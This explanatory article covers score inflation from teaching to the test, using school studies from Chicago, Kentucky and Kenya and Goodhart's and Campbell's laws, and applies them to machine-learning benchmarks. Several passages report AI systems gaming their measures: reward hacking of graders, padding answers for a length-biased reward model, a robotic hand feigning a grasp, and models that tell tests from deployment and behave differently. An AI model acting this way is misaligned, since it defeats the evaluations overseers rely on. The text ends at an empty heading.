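# Teaching to the test in machine learning: how AI systems learn to exploit the conditions under which they are measured

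## What is teaching to the test, and what is the machine version of it?

Teaching to the test means preparing pupils for the questions on a particular exam at the expense of the wider subject the exam is meant to measure. Scores rise, and people who rely on them overestimate how much pupils have learned. AI developers face a version of the same problem. They compare their systems largely by test scores and build each new system with the tests in mind, so a score can rise while the underlying ability barely improves. Some recent systems can also tell a test from ordinary use, and they behave differently in the two.

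No established technical term covers this whole family, though "teaching effect" is a convenient label. Phelps (2017), in *The "Teaching to the Test" Family of Fallacies*, complains that the phrase "teaching to the test" is ambiguous, and rejects the popular belief that high stakes lead to it and so to artificial gains in scores. Koretz (2008), in *Measuring Up*, largely shares the belief that Phelps rejects, but also advises readers to ignore the phrase and ask what kind of preparation took place. It is plainer to speak of a *target*, the quality someone wants to know about, such as a pupil's command of mathematics or an AI system's honesty in everyday use, and a *measure*, the score that stands in for it.

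### A test is a sample

Daniel Koretz, a specialist in educational testing at Harvard, uses an invented case to explain how a test samples a larger body of knowledge. A magazine publisher wants to hire student interns with strong vocabularies. The blogger Eduwonkette (2008), in *Why We Should Care About Test Score Inflation*, cites a figure from Koretz's book that a typical high-school student knows about 11,000 root words. The publisher can't test them all, so it picks 40. "Siliculose" and "bath" would be useless choices because every applicant would miss the first and know the second. "Feckless" is better because only some applicants will know it. The publisher includes it only to help estimate how well applicants know the thousands of words that the test leaves out.

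Suppose there are 20,000 words worth asking about, one applicant knows 11,000 of them (55 per cent), and the publisher draws 40 at random. The applicant will get about 22 right, give or take three. Since 22 out of 40 is 55 per cent, the publisher can roughly estimate that the applicant knows 55 per cent of all 20,000 words, or 11,000. A second applicant, who knows 14,000 words, will get about 28.

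Now suppose somebody gets hold of the test and teaches every applicant the 40 words before they take it. The first applicant scores 40 out of 40. The lesson added only the 18 or so words on the list that this applicant did not already know, so their true vocabulary is now about 11,018 words, a gain of less than 0.2%. Estimating vocabulary from the score as before would give 20,000. The second applicant also scores 40, so the results no longer show the 3,000-word gap between the two. Koretz points out that any remaining differences in score mostly reflect who paid attention during the lesson.

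The test is as good as before, and the applicants do know the 40 words, but we can no longer infer from their scores how many other words they know. This is why testing specialists describe inferences, rather than tests, as valid or invalid. Koretz calls the result *score inflation*, a rise in scores larger than the rise in the target. The usual check is an *audit test*, a second test of the same target that nobody has prepared for. On 40 new words, the first applicant would again score about 22.

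Teaching to the test can inflate scores even when the test is a good one. *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (Koretz, 2005) argues that matching tests to the curriculum is worth doing but does not prevent inflation. Eduwonkette quotes Koretz on a school principal who made a common defence of the practice, that pupils drilled for the state's test would learn important things because the test covered important knowledge. The 40 words might be excellent words too, but whether scores inflate depends on what the pupils stopped learning to make room for them, and on advance knowledge of the test. A column in Education Week (2008) observes that nobody can prepare pupils in a way that inflates scores without knowing something about the coming test, and that tests are usually predictable in content, format or scoring.

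Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, puts the idea more exactly. Everything that affects performance on a test is an "element", and each element has two weights. Its test weight is how much the score moves when performance on that element moves. Its inference weight is how much the element matters to the conclusion that someone wants to draw. In symbols, if *p*ᵢ is performance on element *i*, then

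score = Σ *t*ᵢ*p*ᵢ  and  target = Σ *v*ᵢ*p*ᵢ,

where the *t*ᵢ are test weights and the *v*ᵢ inference weights. In the vocabulary case each of the 40 words has a test weight of 1/40 and the other 19,960 have none, while all 20,000 have an inference weight of 1/20,000. Effort spent where *t* is large and *v* small lifts the score far more than the target. Koretz calls it *reallocation* when teachers move effort from untested parts of a subject to tested ones. *Coaching* is work on elements that the test contains but the target mostly does not, such as the layout of the questions or the details of the marking scheme.

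### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Koretz quotes a 1951 warning by E. F. Lindquist, a pioneer of standardised tests, that the wide and continued use of a test would itself weaken the link between its scores and what educators cared about. The two "laws" that people now cite came a quarter of a century later, and neither was originally about schools.

Around 1970, Bank of England adviser Charles Goodhart and his colleagues estimated how much money people in Britain would hold at a given level of incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for lifting direct limits on bank lending, since a stable relationship would let interest rates alone keep the quantity of money in check. Within a couple of years, the relationship broke down for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, which includes interest-bearing deposits. It held up for a narrower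 total. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) blames much of the breakdown on the change of rules, which left banks free to compete for deposits. They competed until some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and putting the money straight back in a bank, which swelled the official total with no matching growth in incomes.

Goodhart was struck that much the same had happened in most developed countries, and that the worst breakdown nearly always came in whichever definition of money the central bank had picked. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart joked that any regularity statisticians have observed "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In a first-person account that a central banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls this a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

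Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate their own programmes, argued more broadly in 1976 that the more officials use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police force solves. Under pressure to raise it, police treated burglars more leniently if they confessed to other unsolved burglaries, including some that the burglars had probably not committed. Another example came from Texarkana, where private contractors taught struggling pupils for a fee that depended on gains in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test, and defended this by saying that they had achieved the agreed goal of a higher score on that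 test.

Goodhart's remark is about a measure that stops tracking what it used to track. Campbell's also covers damage to the activity being measured. The interns in the vocabulary example lose only a few minutes to their lesson, but pupils whose school has dropped half of algebra to drill the other half are worse off than before, whatever their scores.

The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Strathern (1997), not Goodhart or Campbell. It appears in *'Improving ratings'*, an anthropologist's comment on the auditing of British universities, where "target" means the number that people are told to hit, not the quality behind it. The slogan is stronger than Goodhart's original, which included "tend to", and, as the essay *goodhart as epistemologist* objects, Goodhart was not arguing against targets in general. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026),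 a machine learning paper on a programming test, wrongly credits the slogan to Goodhart and says that Strathern extended it to academia. Lindquist came well before both Goodhart and Campbell. Of those two, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says Campbell arguably came first, while *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) treats their discoveries as independent.

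### How developers train and test a model

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples, called *training data*, instead of from rules written by a programmer. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its outputs fit the examples better. A model could fit them perfectly by storing them, so developers keep some examples back as a *held-out test set* and judge the model on those. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the whole field as relying on this one trick, in which developers can do anything they like with the training set and models compete on the test set.

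A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. MMLU, for example, is a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and Hardt notes that chief executives have recited their company's score on it to shareholders. The sampling argument applies to benchmarks as it does to school tests. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) states that its scores are meaningful only to the extent that its tasks represent the domain, and that even then they are evidence of performance, not of underlying competence.

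Statistical theory says researchers should keep the test set locked away, but in practice they publish it online. That mattered less when developers trained on a known collection of pictures or sentences. Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, train on enormous amounts of text from the web, which may include the test questions. The presence of test questions in training data is called *contamination*.

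Language models first learn to predict the next piece of a text. Many then go through *reinforcement learning*. The model produces an answer or takes an action, a grader (a program, a person or another model) gives it a number called the *reward*, and training makes outputs that earned a high reward more likely. The reward is itself a measure of what the developer wants, and may be a poor one. Many current models also write out their working before they answer. Researchers call this text the *chain of thought* and read it for clues to how the model reached its answer, although it may not be a complete or faithful record. *Deployment* is the release of the model into real use, and most tests are meant to predict how the model will behave there.

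### Three ways for a score to mislead

**Learning only what the test samples.** The applicants with their 40 words are the human example. For machines, *EsoLang-Bench* cites a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, who tested models on new problems designed to match GSM8k, a well-known mathematics benchmark. Accuracy was up to 8% higher on the original problems. Copied questions are the crudest cause of such a gap, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), which likens AI rankings to exam-driven schooling, points out that training data can also raise a score if they merely contain enough to point towards the right answer. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) describe a milder case, in which developers use their knowledge of a coming evaluation when they decide how to train. The researchers do not regard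 this as malpractice, but it distorts comparisons between models because some have had more of this preparation than others. It is close to what Koretz calls reallocation.

**Exploiting the format or the scoring.** A pupil who eliminates wrong answers on a multiple-choice paper can score well on equations without being able to solve them. *EsoLang-Bench* cites a machine example from Gupta and colleagues, who found in 2024 that changing the order of the answers on MMLU cut accuracy by up to 13%. Knowledge of chemistry should not depend on whether the right answer comes second or fourth. The paper concludes that models exploit superficial patterns, which is plausible, though the drop alone does not identify the pattern. Researchers use the term *reward hacking* when a model in reinforcement learning gets its reward through a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task.

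Drivers slow down for a speed camera and speed up again once they have passed it. Similarly, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release carried by AAP, some AI models can now distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour to suit.

These failures need different checks. Koretz notes that pupils who have drilled the tested material do know that material, whereas coaching can exaggerate what they know even about the questions on the test. Fresh questions will expose the drilling, and a change of format will expose many of the coaching tricks. Neither does much to detect behaviour that changes under observation, as with the driver and the camera. A test samples occasions as well as content, but somebody is watching on every occasion it samples, and an audit test is still recognisable as a test even when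 all its questions are new.

### Who does the adapting

Either the test-taker or the teacher may adapt to a test. A pupil adapts by memorising past papers. Reinforcement learning changes a model in a comparable way, by making whatever behaviour earned reward more likely, whether or not anyone wanted it. In schools, the teacher adapts more often than the pupil, and the counterpart in AI is the developer who chooses training data with a benchmark in mind. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay remarks that a worse model may have "simply crammed better for the test", but this attributes the cramming to the model, when the developer chose the data or a web crawl collected the questions by accident.

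Selection can inflate scores without any learning. Suppose the publisher tests 100 applicants who each know exactly 11,000 words and have never seen the test. By luck alone, the best of them will get about 30 out of 40. The publisher hires that applicant and credits them with 15,000 words, but on 40 new words the same person would score about 22. Machine learning relies on this kind of selection. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that the case for a new method largely depends on its beating the best existing score on a relevant benchmark, so methods that score well survive and others disappear, whatever the reason for the score. A developer who trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score is selecting in the same way on a small scale, perhaps without thinking about the test's weaknesses.

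The people who set the measure may also adapt. Goodhart adds that authorities with a target to meet want to report success, and may ignore it when they notice someone manipulating the figures.

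## How far do school test scores rise without learning?

Researchers measure score inflation by comparing the gain on the official test with the gain on an audit test. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where states and districts began judging schools by one set of tests in the 1980s and 1990s while pupils still took others. The share of the official gain that also appears on the audit test varies by subject and place, and it was less than half in several of the best-studied cases.

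### A district that changed its test

Much of the later argument goes back to a study of one school district. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) examined third-graders, aged eight or nine, in a large, poor, unnamed urban district. In the typical school, three-quarters of third-graders received free lunches. The district used commercial multiple-choice tests and published every school's median score. It gave an exam that the researchers call Test C until the spring of 1986, then switched to a similar one, Test B.

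The district reported scores in "grade equivalents", which count years and months of schooling. A score of 4.2 is what a typical pupil gets two months into fourth grade, and an average third-grader tested in spring gets about 3.7. When the district switched from Test C to Test B, the median school's mathematics score dropped from 4.25 to 3.7, about half a school year. By 1990 it had climbed back to 4.3. Koretz and his colleagues suspected that scores had risen only because teachers had got used to Test B, so they gave the abandoned Test C to 840 pupils in 36 schools.

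| Median school, in grade equivalents | Test C in 1986 (official) | Test B in 1990 (official) | Test C in 1990 (researchers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Vocabulary | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.4 |

In mathematics, the pupils of 1990 scored about the same on Test B as the pupils of 1986 had on Test C, but four months lower on Test C. The true gap between the two tests in 1990 was wider. Publishers work out the national average by testing a sample of pupils, and the sample for Test C had been tested seven years earlier and was easier to beat. On newer norms, the median school scored 3.7 on Test C, six months lower than on Test B. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on Test C, and one scored three years and three months lower.

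Around 750 pupils took both tests. In mathematics, the median pupil scored at the 67th percentile nationally on Test B but at the 51st, about average, on Test C.

The reading results are less clear. Reading scores on Test C had fallen by four months since 1986, yet in 1990 the median school did no worse on Test C than on Test B. Reading scores on Test B had hardly risen after the switch, so there was little gain that could have been false. The researchers had expected the problem to be worse in mathematics.

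Scores on two mathematics tests may differ because the tests cover different mathematics, so the team wrote a third test that matched Test B in content but used other kinds of question, including open-ended ones. They expected pupils anywhere to find the new test harder, so they first gave it alongside Test B in two other districts and used those results to put both tests on one scale. After that correction, the district's pupils still scored seven months lower in mathematics and three months lower in reading on the new test than on Test B.

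Pupils may also have tried less hard on a test that did not count. To check this, the researchers gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of Test B, with the same design but different questions, a few weeks after the official exam. Low effort should have lowered these scores too, but they were within one month of the official ones. Practice from the official exam may still have hidden some loss of effort. The researchers also found that the population had changed in some of the district's schools but not on average, so this could not explain the overall fall on Test C.

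Koretz and his colleagues concluded that, by the end of third grade, the official test overstated mathematics achievement by as much as eight months. They called these findings, which cover one grade in one district, preliminary.

### Kentucky and Chicago

Kentucky tried to avoid the problem with a better test, KIRIS, which followed the state's own curriculum standards and asked for written answers. Schools could gain or lose depending on their results. *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997) reported gains in every subject in elementary, middle and high schools, with the largest in reading and mathematics.

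Koretz and Sheila Barron examined those gains in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results*. As an audit test, they used the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of pupils, which teachers have little reason to prepare for. In two years, fourth-grade reading scores on KIRIS rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, enough to move an average pupil past about 77% of the original group. Kentucky's reading scores on NAEP did not change. Its mathematics scores on NAEP rose, but by roughly a quarter as much as on KIRIS.

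Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) surveyed Kentucky's teachers for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*. The teachers attributed their schools' early score gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the exam than to any improvement in knowledge or skills.

Kentucky's fourth-graders did eventually improve in reading, scoring higher on NAEP in 1998 than in 1994, though some of the rise might have come from leaving out more pupils with disabilities. Hoff (1999) reported in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* that a researcher checked this by comparing the excluded children with similar ones who had taken the state's test, and concluded that the gain was as large as first announced.

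Chicago attached much harsher consequences to its test. From 1996–97, pupils in third, sixth and eighth grade had to reach a minimum score in reading and mathematics on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. Those who failed went to summer school, and those who failed again repeated the year. In the first year the city also put 71 elementary schools on probation, where teachers and administrators could lose their jobs. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) followed pupils' records through the change. By 2000, mathematics scores were about 0.30 standard deviations higher than earlier trends and the make-up of the school population would have predicted, and reading scores about 0.20 higher. Scores in comparable cities stayed roughly flat.

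Chicago's pupils also took a state exam, which was timed and multiple-choice like the Iowa test but had somewhat more problem-solving. Their state scores were rising before the new policy and kept rising afterward, with no jump when the policy began. After accounting for the earlier trend, Jacob estimates that the policy slightly lowered state scores. But the state exam is an imperfect check on the Iowa results. Until about 1995 the state exam was the one that mattered, and the city had paid little attention to the Iowa test, so some of the difference between the two sets of scores may come from schools losing interest in the state exam.

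Jacob compared pupils who took the Iowa test in 1998 with those who had answered identical questions in 1994 and 1996. The share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic mathematics, such as arithmetic and ordering numbers, and by 1.7 points on estimation, reading charts and solving word problems. Pupils improved by 5.7 points on calculating with fractions but did not get better at choosing a strategy for a word problem. The Iowa test emphasized basic skills heavily, more so than the state exam did.

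In reading, by contrast, pupils improved about equally on all types of question, but they gained 6.7 points on the last fifth of the exam and only 3.6 on the first fifth. Jacob's explanation is that children kept concentrating to the end because they risked having to repeat a year. Guessing on questions they would otherwise have left blank explains at most 10 to 15% of the gains.

Some of this was learning, since Chicago's children did get better at fractions. But a reader of the results would have wrongly concluded that they had improved as much in mathematics generally. Jacob compares the gains with those from a well-known experiment in Tennessee, where cutting classes from 22 pupils to 15 raised scores by about 0.20 standard deviations at several times the cost of Chicago's policy. The policy was good value judged by the Iowa test, but Jacob could detect no gain from it on the state exam.

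Schools also changed what they taught and which pupils' scores counted. In the grades that Jacob could compare, science and social studies scores rose only a quarter to a half as much as mathematics and reading scores, much as economists' models of jobs with several tasks predict. By 1998 the policy had raised the share of pupils in special education by one to three percentage points, mostly in the weakest schools, and many of those pupils' scores did not count. Excluding these scores explains little of the main result, since Jacob's estimates barely changed when he included them.

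### Which preparation teaches pupils anything

Whether a score gain is real depends on how teachers produced it. *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) sorted test preparation by its likely effect on the validity of gains, and Koretz and Laura Hamilton developed the scheme in a 2006 handbook chapter. The scheme has seven types. Teaching for more hours, working harder and teaching more effectively produce real learning, while cheating produces none. Reallocation, alignment and coaching can produce real learning or only raise scores.

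Whether reallocating teaching time helps pupils depends on what the teacher drops. Pupils benefit if the teacher replaces a topic that hardly matters with more time on fractions, but if the teacher drops geometry because the test rarely includes it, the score overstates what the class knows about mathematics. Alignment, the matching of lessons to published standards, carries the same risk. Coaching on the test format helps when the format itself is the obstacle. A child who has never seen a multiple-choice question may do badly for that reason alone, and half an hour of explanation makes the child's score more accurate. A month of practice papers, however, mainly teaches the child how to do those papers rather than mathematics.

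Lorrie Shepard, one of Koretz's co-authors in 1991, gives an example in *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* (Issues in Science and Technology). A third-grade test showed three ice cream cones and told pupils to circle one-third of them. The district's practice sheets used three umbrellas instead. Shepard writes that many children who have only practised the exercise this way cannot circle two-thirds of three cones, let alone two-thirds of nine lolly sticks. Shepard also describes an experiment by Marilyn Koczor, who taught some pupils to convert Roman numerals to ordinary ones and others to do the reverse. Pupils tested in the direction they had not practised scored 35 to 50 percentile points lower than those tested in the direction they had.

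Practising a particular type of question raises scores only if similar questions appear on the test. In *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era* (2014), Jennifer Jennings and Jonathan Bearak measured how predictable the questions were on state tests in New York, Texas and Massachusetts. Every state publishes a long list of standards that pupils should meet. Jennings and Bearak found that a small number of standards supplied a large part of the marks year after year, while the tests consistently left others out. A teacher could identify both groups from a few old papers. Pupils did better on questions about standards that had carried more marks in earlier years, as one would expect if teachers had noticed the pattern and taught to it. The correlation doesn't prove that they did, since teachers may also spend longer on those topics because they think them important.

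### Cheating by teachers

A teacher can also raise scores by correcting pupils' answer sheets after the exam. Brian Jacob, who wrote the Chicago study, and the economist Steven Levitt developed a way to detect this. IZA World of Labor's *How manipulating test scores affects school accountability and student achievement* describes the two clues they used. The first is a class whose scores jump one year and fall back the next, since altered answers leave pupils knowing no more than before. The second is an unusual pattern of answers, such as the same run of answers on many pupils' sheets, or pupils who get hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Neither clue is proof, and a good teacher followed by a poor one can also produce a jump and a fall, so the two clues work better together.

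Jacob and Levitt then tested their method. Chicago let them retest the suspicious classes and a random selection of others under conditions that made cheating impossible. Scores in the suspicious classes dropped by more than a year's worth of learning on average. Classes that had made large gains without strange answers kept those gains, so the method could distinguish cheating from good teaching. Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating by staff occurred in at least 4 to 5% of the city's elementary classrooms each year.

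That is a lot of cheating, but not enough to explain Chicago's gains. If one class in twenty cheated and raised its scores by a full standard deviation, the city's average would rise by 0.05 standard deviations, a sixth of the gain in mathematics. Cheating's share of the gain would be even smaller, because some of those classes were already cheating before the stakes rose. Jacob reports that the increase in cheating could explain only an extremely small part of the improvement. The method detects only the clumsier cheating, so the real rate must be higher, but it would have to be several times higher to change the conclusion.

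Adults can also raise scores without breaking any rule. Until 2007, markers of England's tests for eleven-year-olds rechecked papers that fell three marks or fewer below a threshold, but not papers just above it. According to IZA World of Labor, the share of pupils above the highest threshold in the 2007 language test was about three percentage points larger than expected from the rest of the distribution. The authorities stopped the practice in 2008, and the excess shrank to less than one percentage point.

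### The dispute over security

Richard Phelps, the sharpest critic of this research, thinks Koretz and his colleagues are wrong about what causes score inflation. Both sides accept that it happens. *Dan Koretz's Big Con*, an attack on Koretz in the Nonpartisan Education Review, describes it as real and common. The dispute is over whether the cause is pressure or schools' failure to keep their tests secure.

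The dispute began in the 1980s, when John Cannell, a doctor in West Virginia, noticed that the state's children kept scoring above the national average despite the state's poor record on other measures. He wrote to other states and found that every one of them was above average in its elementary schools. People called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town on American radio where all the children are above average. Every state can beat the "national average" because publishers set it by testing an earlier group of children. But Cannell mainly blamed dishonesty and lax security. Districts bought the tests, gave them without outside supervision and in many cases used the same questions for years.

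As Phelps points out, almost none of the tests in Cannell's study had formal consequences for anyone. University entrance and professional licensing exams have serious consequences, yet Phelps sees no sign of score inflation in them and attributes this to outsiders running the exams and changing the questions. Phelps concludes that lax security is the necessary and sufficient condition for inflation. Evidence from Italy gives some support to the claim that it is sufficient. Local teachers supervise and mark a national test for primary schools, and IZA World of Labor reports that the south outscores the north on it, the reverse of the pattern on international tests. It attributes much of this reversal to manipulation, which weak supervision of staff can encourage even where nobody is under pressure.

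The "necessary" half is much harder to defend. In *The Source of Lake Wobegon [updated]*, Phelps (2010) used Cannell's figures to calculate how far each state's scores stood above the national average, after subtracting its lead on NAEP. By that rough measure, states with tight security had 8.9 points of inflation and states with lax security had 10.6, as Phelps predicted. But states with a high-stakes test somewhere in their system had 11.4 points, against 8.2 for those without. The gap for stakes is almost twice the gap for security, though Phelps notes that it is not statistically significant. About two dozen states are also too few for either comparison to be strong evidence.

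Phelps has other objections to the 1991 study. The district was anonymous, so nobody can repeat the work or check the results independently. Koretz and colleagues explained that many districts refused to take part because of the political risk, and that one of the main sites pulled out a few weeks before testing, although Phelps complains that they never said what they were protecting the district from. Phelps also objects to calling the test "high-stakes" when the district only published the results. That is a fair complaint about the word, but it doesn't affect the six-month gap between the tests, and Chicago's policy would count as high-stakes by anyone's definition.

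In both the district and Chicago, the scores fit teachers who knew what kinds of question were coming better than teachers who had seen the paper. The district's pupils did about as well on the parallel form of Test B, which had different questions, and did badly only when the test itself changed. If leaked questions had raised their scores, they should have done much worse on the parallel form. Chicago never used the same paper two years running, though it did reuse old ones. Leaked questions would probably have raised marks there on every kind of question, but in mathematics the basic skills improved more than twice as much as the rest.

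Phelps and Koretz partly agree here. Phelps counts it as lax security when a state reuses questions until honest teachers come to know them. Education Week's column on the subject treats predictability as a condition for score inflation. The two differ over new questions of a familiar kind. Keeping a new test secure doesn't stop teachers from using old papers to prepare students for such questions.

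Phelps also doubts that drilling students on a test's format works. Phelps cites a review of 21 published comparisons, in which coaching raised scores on the SAT, a university entrance exam, by only 0.09 standard deviations in the verbal section and 0.16 in mathematics. This evidence against coaching courses is less relevant to Chicago, where schools had all year to prepare students and the gains in mathematics came from changes in what they taught.

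The last objection applies to audit tests in general. Phelps cites many studies showing that pupils do not try hard on tests that do not count, which would make the audit score too low and the official score look inflated. This is a serious problem for comparisons made at a single moment, but less so for trends. If pupils made equally little effort on NAEP in 1992 and 1994, both scores would be too low, but the change between them would be unaffected. Low effort could therefore explain why Kentucky's scores rose sharply on the official test and stayed flat on NAEP only if pupils had also tried steadily less hard on NAEP. The objection is stronger for Chicago, where pupils plainly did try harder on the test that counted. Later researchers have avoided the problem by including unfamiliar questions in the official exam itself.

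### When pressure does produce learning

Some gains do carry over to other tests. Shepard, a critic of high-stakes testing, notes that pupils in Texas made real progress on NAEP, though less than on the state's own test. The economist Dan Goldhaber makes a stronger case, using Washington, DC, in Education Next's *The Testing Charade*, a review of a book by Koretz. Washington had one of the country's toughest systems for judging teachers, based partly on test scores, and over a decade its pupils made impressive gains on both NAEP and the city's tests. Koretz replies in Education Next's *A Realistic Perspective on High-Stakes Testing* that Goldhaber has no answer to 25 years of research showing that score inflation is common and often very large. Both can be right, since pupils in Washington could have learned more even though scores in Kentucky were inflated.

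None of these American cities and states chose at random which schools would be put under pressure, but researchers in Kenya and India did. *Teacher Incentives* (2010), by Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer, studied 100 Kenyan primary schools. In half of them, teachers could win prizes worth up to 43% of a month's salary if pupils did well in the district's exams. Scores rose on those exams, but not on a separate exam that did not affect the prizes. Teachers were absent as often as before and set no more homework, but they held more sessions to prepare pupils for the exams. The gains faded after the prizes stopped.

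Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman ran a larger trial in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, reported in *Teacher Performance Pay* (2011). Teachers in 200 randomly chosen government schools could earn a bonus that grew with their pupils' average improvement, while 100 other schools carried on as usual. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language than pupils in the other schools. The tests included both textbook-style questions and questions that tested understanding in unfamiliar ways, and pupils in the bonus schools did better on both. They also did better in science and social studies, for which teachers received no bonus.

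Like the Kenyan teachers, the Indian teachers were absent as often as before, but they reported setting more homework and classwork, holding extra classes and giving practice tests. The exams may partly explain the difference. The Indian exam included unfamiliar questions, so pupils drilled only on textbook questions would have missed those marks. In Kenya, a few more sessions on the usual sort of question were enough to raise scores.

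## When does pressure on a measure make it worse?

Bonuses for teachers raised learning in Andhra Pradesh, while in Kenya they mostly raised marks on one exam, so pressure alone does not make a measure worse. Economists and computer scientists have modeled what else matters. In most of their models, a little pressure on an imperfect measure does some good, and harm begins only when the pressure passes a point that depends on how closely the measure follows the target.

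### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into four types, according to what breaks the link between measure and target.

The mildest is *regressional*, the failure of the publisher who hired the luckiest of 100 applicants. A school that gives scholarships for top marks makes the same mistake, as does a developer who has a model write a hundred answers and keeps the one that an automatic grader happened to overrate. This happens with any measure that is less than exact. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out how large the effect is. If a mark is knowledge plus luck, the two are independent and both follow bell curves, and luck averages zero, then

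expected knowledge = average + (mark − average) × Var(knowledge) / (Var(knowledge) + Var(luck)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, a pupil who scored 20 marks above average probably has knowledge worth only 10 above. But the fraction is always positive, so a higher mark still points to more knowledge. Luck of this kind leads the school to expect too much of its scholars, and gives it no reason to stop choosing by marks.

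*Extremal* failures, which can do real harm, occur when the link between a measure and its goal holds over the ordinary range where people observed it but breaks down outside that range. Pupils who read a passage quickly may usually understand it better, but a school that admits only the very fastest readers could end up with the ones who skimmed. Gao and colleagues give the example of a grading model trained only on cases where longer answers beat shorter ones. It will keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the length at which they stop improving. The researchers had seen this problem in other experiments, where trained models wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

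In the *causal* type, somebody raises the measure in a way that doesn't improve the target. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine two tests whose marks are correlated partly because some pupils are good at tests in general. If a teacher trains the class in exam technique, marks may rise, but marks on one test then predict marks on the other less well. Answer length can fail as a measure in the same way. Informative answers tend to be long, so a grading model may learn to reward length, and a chatbot trained on its scores will then pad its answers without adding information.

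The *adversarial* type requires a second party with its own aims. Bengt Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), reports that an investigation in Atlanta found that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 test and that 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers. As a machine example, Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as though it was grasping a ball without doing so. The hand had no plan to deceive anyone, but Manheim and Garrabrant's category includes any agent that responds to a reward in a way its designer did not intend. Gao and colleagues use "adversarial" only for a model that actively manipulates its grader, and they thought their own models were too weak to do that. That assumption is no longer safe for models that can tell a test from ordinary use.

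### What people neglect when someone measures part of the job

This classification is little help in judging how much pressure a measure can take. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom had studied that question much earlier, starting from a dispute about paying teachers by test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder. Critics thought teachers would drill basic skills instead of encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, and preferred a fixed wage. The usual economic model could not represent the critics' argument, because its worker had one task and only decided how hard to work at it. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave the worker several tasks.

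Suppose a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures perfectly, and higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. Let *B*₁ be the value of a little more effort on basic skills and *B*₂ the value of a little more on thinking. Let *s* be the amount of effort on thinking that the teacher drops for each extra unit spent on basic skills. The best rate of pay per unit of measured skill is then

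pay rate = *B*₁ − *sB*₂.

The school should pay for what the extra effort produces, minus the value of what it displaces. If teaching basic skills and teaching thinking are both worth 1, and *s* is one-half, the best rate is 0.5. If teaching thinking is worth 3, the best rate is −0.5, so the school would ideally penalise high scores. But teachers could easily lower scores on purpose, so the school should pay nothing for scores, even though the test is perfectly accurate. *s* can also be negative. If lessons in basic skills make thinking easier to teach, the school should pay more for test scores than the basic skills alone are worth. If the test is inaccurate, incentives should be weaker, because teachers dislike having their pay depend on luck.

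Holmstrom and Milgrom use home repairs as an extreme case. A householder can easily tell whether a builder finished on time, but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. Speed and these other qualities compete for the builder's attention, so any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads the builder to put all their effort into speed. If the job is worthless without careful work, the best contract is a fixed price with no bonus. This result assumes that people will do some work willingly without a bonus. If they won't, a fixed wage won't get the work done, and the critics of test-based pay lose much of their argument.

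Another solution, which Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend, is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, with strong incentives only for the first. For example, one teacher could teach basic skills and be paid by results, while a colleague on a fixed wage taught thinking.

The model fits some of what firms do. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, fast-food chains such as McDonald's owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid the chain at most 10% of their sales, whereas managers of the company's own restaurants typically received no bonus for sales or profit. A manager on a large commission might increase this month's sales in ways that harm the business, because the company would bear the loss, but a franchisee who did so would bear it personally.

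### A worked case of distortion

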